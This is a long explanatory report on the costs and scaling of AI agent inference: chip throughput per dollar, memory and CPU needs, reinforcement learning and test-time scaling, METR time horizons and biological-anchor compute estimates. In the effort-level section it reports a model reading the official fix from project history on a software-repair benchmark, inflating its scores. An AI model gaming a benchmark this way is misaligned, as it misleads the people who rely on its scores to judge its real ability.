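The B300 and B200 delivered about equal throughput per dollar, and SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* shows the B300 costing 10% more than the B200 to run the same model at one fixed response speed. The B300's extra memory helped at heavy loads. Similarly, the old H200 was competitive on cost when serving few users but fell behind at high throughput because it had too little HBM.

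Poor software can waste good hardware. In one test of a GB200 system, the software kept sending sessions to chips that did not hold their caches, so the system reused 28.8% of its input when 96% was possible. Fixing how AMD's own serving program stored caches raised reuse from 5.6% to 96.45%. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that, on AgentX, its tuning software gave B200 chips three times the peak throughput they reached with vLLM, a widely used serving program, which put them ahead of every comparable published GB300 result. The differences between chip generations in these tables are therefore partly due to the software running on them.

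Vendors also tend to quote their best point on the curve. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurements of Vera Rubin, which show up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt and a 35-fold lower cost per token. AgentX figures that Faisal reported in November suggest a much smaller difference in cost. Amazon's Trainium3 chip delivered up to 2.28 times as much per dollar as the GB300, and Nvidia's figures put Vera Rubin at 3.3 times Trainium3, so Vera Rubin would deliver about 7.5 times as much per dollar as the GB300. The two comparisons may use different models, speeds and software, but a buyer who planned around the 35-fold figure could end up with far too few chips.

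Trainium3's lead over Nvidia's GB300 comes mostly from its lower price. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour of one Trainium3 chip costs a large cloud company $1.05, compared with $2.31 for GB300. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 performed only 4% better, and the GB300 produced its first token sooner. SemiAnalysis calls the Trainium3 results a preview that may still change.

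### Twenty-five times or two and a half

Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to replace FLOP/s in comparisons of AI chips. Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could serve, expressed in GB300-equivalents.

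How far newer chips outperform older ones depends heavily on the measure. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agent work, although the GB300 does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. The 25-fold figure is modeled rather than measured, but the AgentX results point the same way. On Qwen3.5, a smaller open model, the B300 delivered 12 times as much per dollar as the H100.

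A calculation with Kimi K2.6 shows how such a gap can arise. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of HBM in total. The model's parameters take up 500, which leaves room for the caches of about 31 sessions of 128,000 tokens each, or four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes, enough for the parameters and about 4,500 such sessions, or 63 per chip. Each GB300 has 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 but can hold 16 times as many of these sessions. An operator could free up memory by spreading the model over several H100 servers, but then more data would have to cross the slower links between servers.

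The index also shows the value of fast links between chips. A GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300 in a server of eight, although both use the same kind of silicon. Mixture-of-experts models benefit especially, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Spreading those experts across a large group of closely linked chips also leaves more memory for caches.

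Adding up the world's chips by FLOP/s therefore underestimates how much agent work they can do and how fast that capacity is growing. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents rose almost twice as much as 8-bit computing capacity.

### One ordinary processor for every AI chip?

Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the tools, move data and manage requests. AMD reports that chatbot systems used one CPU for every four to eight AI chips, and that agents are moving the ratio towards one CPU or more per AI chip. According to Quartz, AMD raised its forecast for server CPU market growth from 18% to more than 35% a year, which would take the market past $120 billion by 2030. AMD sells both kinds of chip, so it has a commercial interest in forecasting that customers will need more CPUs without needing fewer AI chips.

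The agent benchmarks do not yet establish how much CPU capacity agents need. AA-AgentPerf replaces each tool call with a delay drawn from real durations, which range from under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds with a median of about 1, and Artificial Analysis has only announced plans to test CPUs. The delays still allow a rough estimate. In the AgentX test with 384 sessions on eight B300 chips, each chip served 48 agents. Suppose an agent spends about seven seconds writing 400 tokens at 60 per second, then waits one second for a tool. About six of the 48 agents would be using tools at any moment. If each tool call keeps one processor core busy, a 96-core CPU could serve about 16 AI chips.

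Agents that use heavier tools need more cores. Compiling a large program or running its tests can take minutes and use many cores, and AA-AgentPerf includes no delays that long. If agents spent half their time on tools and each call used four cores, 48 agents would keep all 96 cores busy. Half is close to the highest share of idle time in the KAIST experiments. AMD's ratio is therefore plausible for agents that build and test software all day, but it looks far too high for agents that mostly read files, search and make small edits.

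CPUs can also delay the AI chips in a less visible way. Quilici and colleagues found that the software that directs requests to chips could become the bottleneck, because its work grows with the number and length of the conversations it tracks. Another program converted the entire conversation into tokens again on every turn. When its developers changed it to convert only the new part, the average processing time fell from 185 to 11 milliseconds. Better code removed most of the work in this case, even though such delays look like a shortage of CPUs.

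Counting processors also overstates how much money is involved. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks already have one CPU for every two AI chips, so a one-to-one ratio would double the number of CPUs per AI chip for their buyers. Quartz also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents will add $32.5 billion to $60 billion of demand for data-centre CPUs by 2030. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what the five largest US cloud and AI infrastructure providers committed to capital spending in 2026 alone.

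### What to add first

Agents that run long sessions on a large model usually need more memory before any other hardware, and not all of it has to be HBM. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested this on one server with eight B300 chips, which ran 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours. Nexithon Technologies reports that with HBM alone, the server lost so many caches that 60% of its prefill repeated earlier work. With shared flash storage added to hold the caches, the same eight chips produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour, and the share of requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Other operators may gain much less, because WEKA sells this kind of storage and chose a load that HBM alone could not handle.

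Slower memory can substitute for HBM when a session isn't generating text, because fetching a cache takes much less time than rebuilding it. In one AMD test that Quilici and colleagues cite, loading 32,000 tokens of context from the memory attached to the CPU took about 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took 2.5 seconds. Sessions that are generating text still need HBM, because the chips reread those sessions' caches for every token.

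High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes attached to AI chips, so an operator who needs more memory has to buy more chips, even if it doesn't need their arithmetic units. Sales of AI chips may therefore overstate how much arithmetic agents need.

Faster links are the next priority for models too large for one server, but they are not always worth the price. Quilici and colleagues found that for MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion parameters, servers of eight B200 or B300 chips delivered more per dollar than the 72-chip racks, partly because the racks cost more and the software did not yet use their links well.

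More arithmetic capacity helps most when agents can reuse little earlier computation, such as when they read large amounts of new text, start many sub-agents or lose their caches. Operators can give this work to a separate group of chips that do only prefill, and leave decode to chips with plenty of fast memory. The right ratio of the two depends on how much new text agents read for each token they write, which can change when the agent's software is updated.

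## Does more computing make agents more capable?

More computing usually makes agents more capable, but each further gain tends to take several times as much computing as the last, and some ways of using the extra computing make an agent worse. Developers can use it to pretrain a model on more text, put the model through more reinforcement learning, or let the finished model do more work on each task.

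### Eight times the compute for 10% less error

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its average error, called the loss, falls smoothly as training compute rises. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the attention formula given earlier, described the relationship as a power law, where *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant:

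**loss = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)⁰·⁰⁵**

Because the exponent is so small, reducing the loss takes much more compute. Cutting it by 10% takes (1 ÷ 0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2, times as much. A second 10% cut brings the total to about 68 times the original amount, and a third brings it to about 556 times.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their own model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, beat one with 280 billion parameters that had taken about the same compute. They fitted this formula, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

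**loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*⁰·³⁴ + 411 ÷ *D*⁰·²⁸**

The 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, because no model can predict text perfectly. If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and tokens, halving the part of the loss above 1.69 takes about 90 times as much compute.

A lower loss does not translate directly into an ability to fix bugs or book flights. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives a rough measure of ability, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same 2 trillion tokens, so their training compute rose in proportion to their size. The 7-billion-parameter model scores 94 and the 70-billion one 114, a gain of about 19 points for ten times the compute. However, the scores for these old models are very uncertain, and the 34-billion-parameter version scores slightly below the 13-billion one.

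### One bit per attempt

Much of the recent improvement may come from reinforcement learning, the stage of practice on tasks described earlier. The best score on the index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

The timing can't show how much of the gain came from training, because reasoning models also write much more text before they answer. Comparisons between related models have the same problem. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 140 on the index, and Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot trained further for long reasoning, scores 145. Both the extra training and the longer reasoning contributed to the five-point difference.

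Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that reinforcement learning can keep delivering such gains at a reasonable price. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn per unit of computing in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. In reinforcement learning, an agent may write thousands or millions of tokens and then receive only a signal of whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that this reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

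The figure is worse for hard tasks. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the result of an attempt carries this much information on average:

**−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits**

An agent learns more slowly from tasks it can barely do than from tasks it completes half the time. A pass-or-fail result provides an average of only 0.08 bits of information when the agent succeeds one time in a hundred, compared with 1 bit when it succeeds half the time.

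One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in a page of text concerns the wording of that page, whereas a test result shows whether the model's code works. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and mainly has to make good behaviour more frequent. Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt by scoring the intermediate steps or by training the next model on the full text of successful attempts. These replies weaken the argument that little information means little progress, but they don't show how capable reinforcement learning can make agents.

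Ord's other argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), is based on two curves that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much computing per problem improved its score about as much as giving it 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of long reasoning. If so, much of the improvement requires extra computing on every task.

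One competition and one early model are weak evidence for a general law, and training methods have changed since 2024. Ord's point about budgets is harder to dispute. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, doing ten times as much of it raises total spending by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, the same increase multiplies total spending by 5.5. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may have come from scaling up reinforcement learning while it was still a small share of the budget. If so, a forecast that extends the trend underestimates the cost of the next tenfold increase.

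### Ten tries at a one-in-ten task

Test-time scaling means using more computing on each task to get better results. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods by how they use the extra computing. A model can continue one line of reasoning for longer. This is simple, but a mistaken starting idea persists unless the model itself corrects it. The model can also make several complete attempts, and a vote or a checker then selects one. Or it can search, scoring unfinished attempts and continuing only the promising ones.

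Repeated attempts have the simplest mathematics. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

**chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ**

If *p* is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one correct answer, 22 attempts give 90% and 44 give 99%. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% takes as many attempts as reaching 90%.

The formula gives only the chance that at least one answer is correct. Finding that answer is easy for code with a complete set of tests. Without such a check, a vote among the answers helps only if the correct one is the most common, and it often isn't when only 10% of answers are correct.

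An imperfect checker sets a limit that more attempts can't raise. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 5% of the wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer that passes. The chance that this answer is correct is

***p* ÷ (*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))**

This is 69% when *p* is 10% and 17% when *p* is 1%, however many attempts the agent makes. Harder tasks therefore need more accurate checkers as well as more attempts. Hariri and colleagues point out that choosing the highest-scoring answer has a similar weakness, because a larger set of answers is more likely to contain wrong ones that happen to score well.

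The formula also assumes one value of *p*, while real tasks vary. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would solve 97% of them. With the pattern METR found, five attempts would solve at most about two-thirds.

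Search can avoid some of the waste. Li, Deng and colleagues' *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions requiring several facts. After each step, the model that runs the agent also estimates how much progress the step made. The agent then chooses a partial attempt to extend, with probability proportional to the attempt's score raised to the power 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the share of the budget left. Given two attempts with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the better one 67% of the time at the start and 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget remains. On a small budget, this method outperformed independent attempts with four times the resources.

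### Voting on every click

Agents make many decisions in a row, so extra computing can go into each step rather than into whole attempts. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tried this with a web-browsing agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. At each step, the model proposed several next actions, such as clicking a button or typing in a box, and the agent took the one proposed most often. In other versions, the agent called the model again to judge the proposals, either at every step or only when the proposals were divided.

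They tested the agent on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite and 300 from Online-Mind2Web, which has longer tasks on real websites. Dividing their token counts by their success rates gives the tokens used per completed task:

| Method | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per success | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 38.8% | 0.25 million | 22.6% | 0.75 million |
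| Vote among 20 proposals | 43.0% | 4.2 million | 15.1% | 24 million |
| Five proposals, judge at every step | 42.8% | 1.0 million | 27.4% | 3.5 million |
| Five proposals, judge only when votes are divided | 47.9% | 0.85 million | 32.0% | 2.9 million |

Voting among 20 proposals used about 20 times as many tokens as taking the first one. Voting scored four points higher on the first benchmark but more than seven points lower on the second. Lee and colleagues suspect that on the longer tasks, votes split between actions that meant the same thing but were worded differently.

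The judge did harm when it overruled a clear majority. The agent succeeded on 35.0% of tasks where this happened at least once, compared with 46.9% of the others. Using the judge only on steps where the vote was divided avoided much of this harm and saved tokens. The last row shows the result with the best threshold for what counts as divided. The average on WebArena-Lite across all the thresholds tested was 45.6%, still better than voting.

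Even this method used three to four times as many tokens per completed task as the plain agent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra tasks completed. On WebArena-Lite, each extra task took about 3.4 million additional tokens, roughly 14 times what the plain agent used per completed task.

### Paying for more effort

Most users control test-time computing with a setting called reasoning effort, whose levels range from "none" or "low" to "max". They have to choose a level before they know how hard the task is. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measures how eight recent models perform at different levels on two sets of exam questions and two agent benchmarks.

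Agents often solved more tasks at higher effort settings, but they also cost more on tasks that didn't need the extra effort. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the most expensive setting cost up to 42 times as much as the cheapest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol cost $0.27 per easy software repair at low effort and $1.24 at its "xhigh" setting, partly because it made 28.4 calls per repair instead of 14.7. At high effort, agents checked their own work more often, whether or not they succeeded.

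Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On easy tasks, the smaller GPT-5.6-luna averaged 5.4 calls at low reasoning effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, where it cost 4.6 times as much. Some reasoning before each step can reduce the total cost by preventing unnecessary steps.

Agents sometimes failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each agent task only once per effort level, and in a check with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as they would by chance. The losses are therefore poor evidence that extra thinking makes an agent worse, but they show that a single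 run at higher effort can fail a task that a run at lower effort solved.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort came from finding the answer instead of working it out. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, each project's history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh". After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Benchmark scores can therefore exaggerate how much additional computing improves problem-solving.

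The cheapest improvement was to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if an outside check failed. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Results were equal or better for every model and benchmark, although four of the eight models cost more on Terminal-Bench. The comparison favours this approach because it allows a second attempt, while always using the highest effort allows only one. The approach also depends on a reliable check, which many everyday tasks lack.

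### When one agent is enough

Developers can also spend more computing by running several agents together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly at Google and separate from the KAIST researchers, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, and gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of total steps.

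The results depended mostly on whether the work could be split into separate parts. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 35% for the best team and 17% for a team whose members didn't communicate.

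For example, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall in the game, move the materials into place and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third job needed its own agent, and the messages between agents used up part of the budget.

Across all benchmarks, teams of agents performed 0.3% worse on average than single agents, though the difference varied hugely. The researchers estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Adding agents tended to lower results once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks, but this threshold is only a rough guide. On a set of office tasks, a team that debated its decisions scored 66%, even though a single agent scored 63%. The formula behind the threshold explained about 37% of the variation in results held back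 to test it.

If the threshold holds, better models reduce the need for teams on any fixed set of tasks, though people may use the same models for harder work where teams help again. Teams can also finish sooner, which may justify the extra tokens. Choosing a team's size to minimize tokens per agent would be a mistake, however. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

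### From two hours to a week

All these routes contribute to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks agents can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to that human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

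GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The 12-hour estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

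In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one of them and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

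The estimate of how fast agents' time horizons are growing is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

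A doubling of the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster therefore can't assume that each doubling takes the same multiple of computing.

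The horizons also don't separate the effects of different kinds of computing. A new model may have had more pretraining, more reinforcement learning and better training methods than the last one, and it may use more tokens per task. METR's results page doesn't list the cost per task. METR limits the tokens for each run but checks that the limit was high enough, so a horizon shows what an agent can do when it has plenty of tokens.

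### What a long run costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task at the edge of its ability by the number of hours the task would take a person. Suppose one model completes 20-hour tasks for $200 and its successor completes 40-hour tasks for $600. The successor can do tasks twice as long, but its hourly cost is $15 rather than $10. Using METR's data on time horizons and spending, Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the leading models was rising, and that for some it was approaching what people charge. If the trend continued, agents could become able to do long tasks well before they were worth the cost of running.

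One reply is that the cost of getting a model's best result is a poor guide to the cost of ordinary use. The studies of effort and voting found that the last few points of performance use a large share of the tokens, and users can avoid this by accepting slightly worse results. The cost of a task that agents can already do also tends to fall over time, so a task may be expensive only while agents can barely do it.

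*GPT-6 Astra*, an article in the newsletter Latent.Space (2026), describes the new model as an AI engineer that costs less than $6 an hour. The newsletter's writers had used over 20 billion tokens in early access. At $6 an hour, a 40-hour job would cost $240 if the agent took as long as a person. If half the attempts succeeded and users could reliably spot the failures, each completed job would cost $480 on average. A person on the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, the figure Sun and colleagues use, would earn about $1,340 for those 40 hours, and a software engineer would earn more.

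That calculation favours agents, but it relies on one newsletter's experience with jobs its writers chose. Latent.Space also reports that the model can keep track of its work over billions of tokens in a single session. At the January 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.5, reading a billion tokens from the cache would cost $500, and processing them without the cache would cost $5,000. We can't work out the cost of a week-long job from the hourly price alone, and no public measurement of that cost exists for the newest models.

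Reliability could add much more to the bill. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), also by Ord, suggests that an agent may have a constant chance of going wrong during each minute of a task, measured in human time. If its 50% horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

**2^(−*t* ÷ *h*)**

Under this model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 13 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. An organization that needs dependable work could therefore rely on the agent only for tasks much shorter than 40 hours.

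METR's findings for GPT-5 don't fit well with a constant risk of failure per minute, which would produce more mixed results across attempts at the same task. An agent that always completes some two-hour tasks and never completes others is probably failing for reasons specific to the task. This matters for hardware because retries can overcome random failures but won't help much when the agent lacks a skill.

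### Work without an answer key

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six leading models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. People graded the results against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though.

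On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. They did much better on problems that have a definite answer. Latent.Space reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model in Hong's test, scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

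METR (2026) found a similar gap. It judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain part of the difference, because it works best where a program can quickly mark an attempt right or wrong. A choice of research direction can't be marked that way, or can be marked only years later.

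Neither test varied the amount of computing, so the results don't rule out that more would help, but they do show that these weaknesses remain in models already trained with very large amounts of compute. More computing could fix some of the weaknesses more easily than others. A user can tell an agent not to stop at its first attempt and pay for ten drafts. But an agent that prefers its own work to better work is a bad judge of those drafts, and producing more of them doesn't improve its judgment. A person can choose among them instead, but then the reviewer's time, which more chips won't increase, limits how much work gets done.

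## How much computing would it take to train a human-level agent?

Published estimates run from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. One of today's largest data centres could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour but would need trillions of years to perform 10⁴¹. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how efficiently a machine can learn, and partly because forecasters mean different things by "human-level". An AI would need much less ability to do an office worker's job than to transform the world economy.

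### Ten brains to a chip

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) examines how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any mental task as well as a brain does. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when such AI might arrive.

The method Carlsmith trusted most counts signals in the brain. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal roughly once every 1 to 10 seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total.

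Another method starts from a part of the nervous system that software can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this less weight because the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain. A third uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Carlsmith only sketched the fourth method, which compares how much information moves within brains and computers.

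Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is under a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. These figures are estimates of what would suffice, and a better design than the brain's might need much less.

A single GB200 chip can nominally do 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, but it doesn't have enough memory to store a brain's synapses. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100 terabytes, which would fill more than seven of the 72-chip racks described earlier. Carlsmith warned about this limit and cited a researcher whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connections, so it regenerated them at every step instead. The chip would also need the right software, which AI developers create by training.

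### From one childhood to all of evolution

Carlsmith's estimate became an input to a much larger calculation by Cotra, a colleague at the same foundation. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the computing needed to train "transformative AI", which might raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of this work, focuses mainly on AI that can automate the research behind scientific progress. This is a high bar, since an AI could match people in many jobs without being transformative in this sense.

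Cotra considered six biological quantities that might indicate the training compute required with the methods of 2020. The simplest treats growing up as a training run. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

**10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

Cotra thought this estimate was far too low and multiplied it by about 1,000. AI models learn from much more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, was trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with expectations about objects, faces and language that a model has to learn. Cotra then gave less weight to the low end of the range, because companies could already afford runs of that size in 2020 and none had produced transformative AI, which raised the central estimate from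 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

Three of the other anchors use the brain only to set the size of the model, and take the rest from experience with neural networks:

**training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples**

Cotra assumed a model that does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times the figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of parameters. The length of each example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is the most uncertain term. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is about a second of experience for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company.

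Cotra's central estimate of the training compute is about 10³¹ FLOP if each example lasts 32 seconds, which implies roughly 30 trillion examples. The estimate rises to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP if each example lasts about nine hours, and to 10³⁸ FLOP if each lasts a year.

The genome anchor also assumes a brain-sized amount of computation and training examples that each last for years, but it assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. A model with far fewer parameters needs far fewer examples, so the estimate falls to 3 × 10³³. Cotra doubted that researchers could find such a compact design. If they could, they should have been able to spend about $2 million to train a mouse-sized model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person does, and no such model existed in 2020.

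The last anchor is the total computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons evolved, a period of about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm, that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, and that each performed 10,000 FLOP/s. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s across all animals and 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

The last column of the table converts these estimates into time on the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI says has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. The conversion assumes that each H100 has a stated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs at 40% of that speed.

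| Anchor | Central estimate, 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Time at New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 1 year |
| Neural network, short examples | 10³¹ | 20% | 1,100 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 340,000 years |
| Neural network, medium examples | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3.4 million years |
| Neural network, long examples | 10³⁸ | 15% | 11 billion years |
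| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 11 trillion years |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even evolution's total computing would not be enough. The evolution anchor isn't a strict upper limit, because it counts only the computing done by brains and leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. It is still probably far too high. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's training used less computing than evolution did in a second, and Grok 4's used about as much as evolution did in 50 seconds.

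The weighted estimates centre on about 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra expected the cost of reaching any given target to fall as chips got cheaper and methods improved. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the model's estimated chance that the required computing would be within reach by 2050 was 46%, and Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050.

### Five hundred lifetimes in one training run

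Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the unadjusted estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human brain's computation over a lifetime. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies a lifetime total of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training took about five times the top of that range.

The newest models have probably used more computing than Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a leading run in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, although developers rarely publish the totals. Every model in Hong's test fell short of Epoch AI's standard, so a human lifetime's worth of computing is evidently not enough, with current methods, to train an agent that does office work reliably.

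The comparison can't show that 10²⁴ FLOP would be too little for a better method. If Carlsmith's figure is about right, every adult has learned with about that much. The comparison also doesn't refute Cotra's adjusted estimate of 10²⁸.

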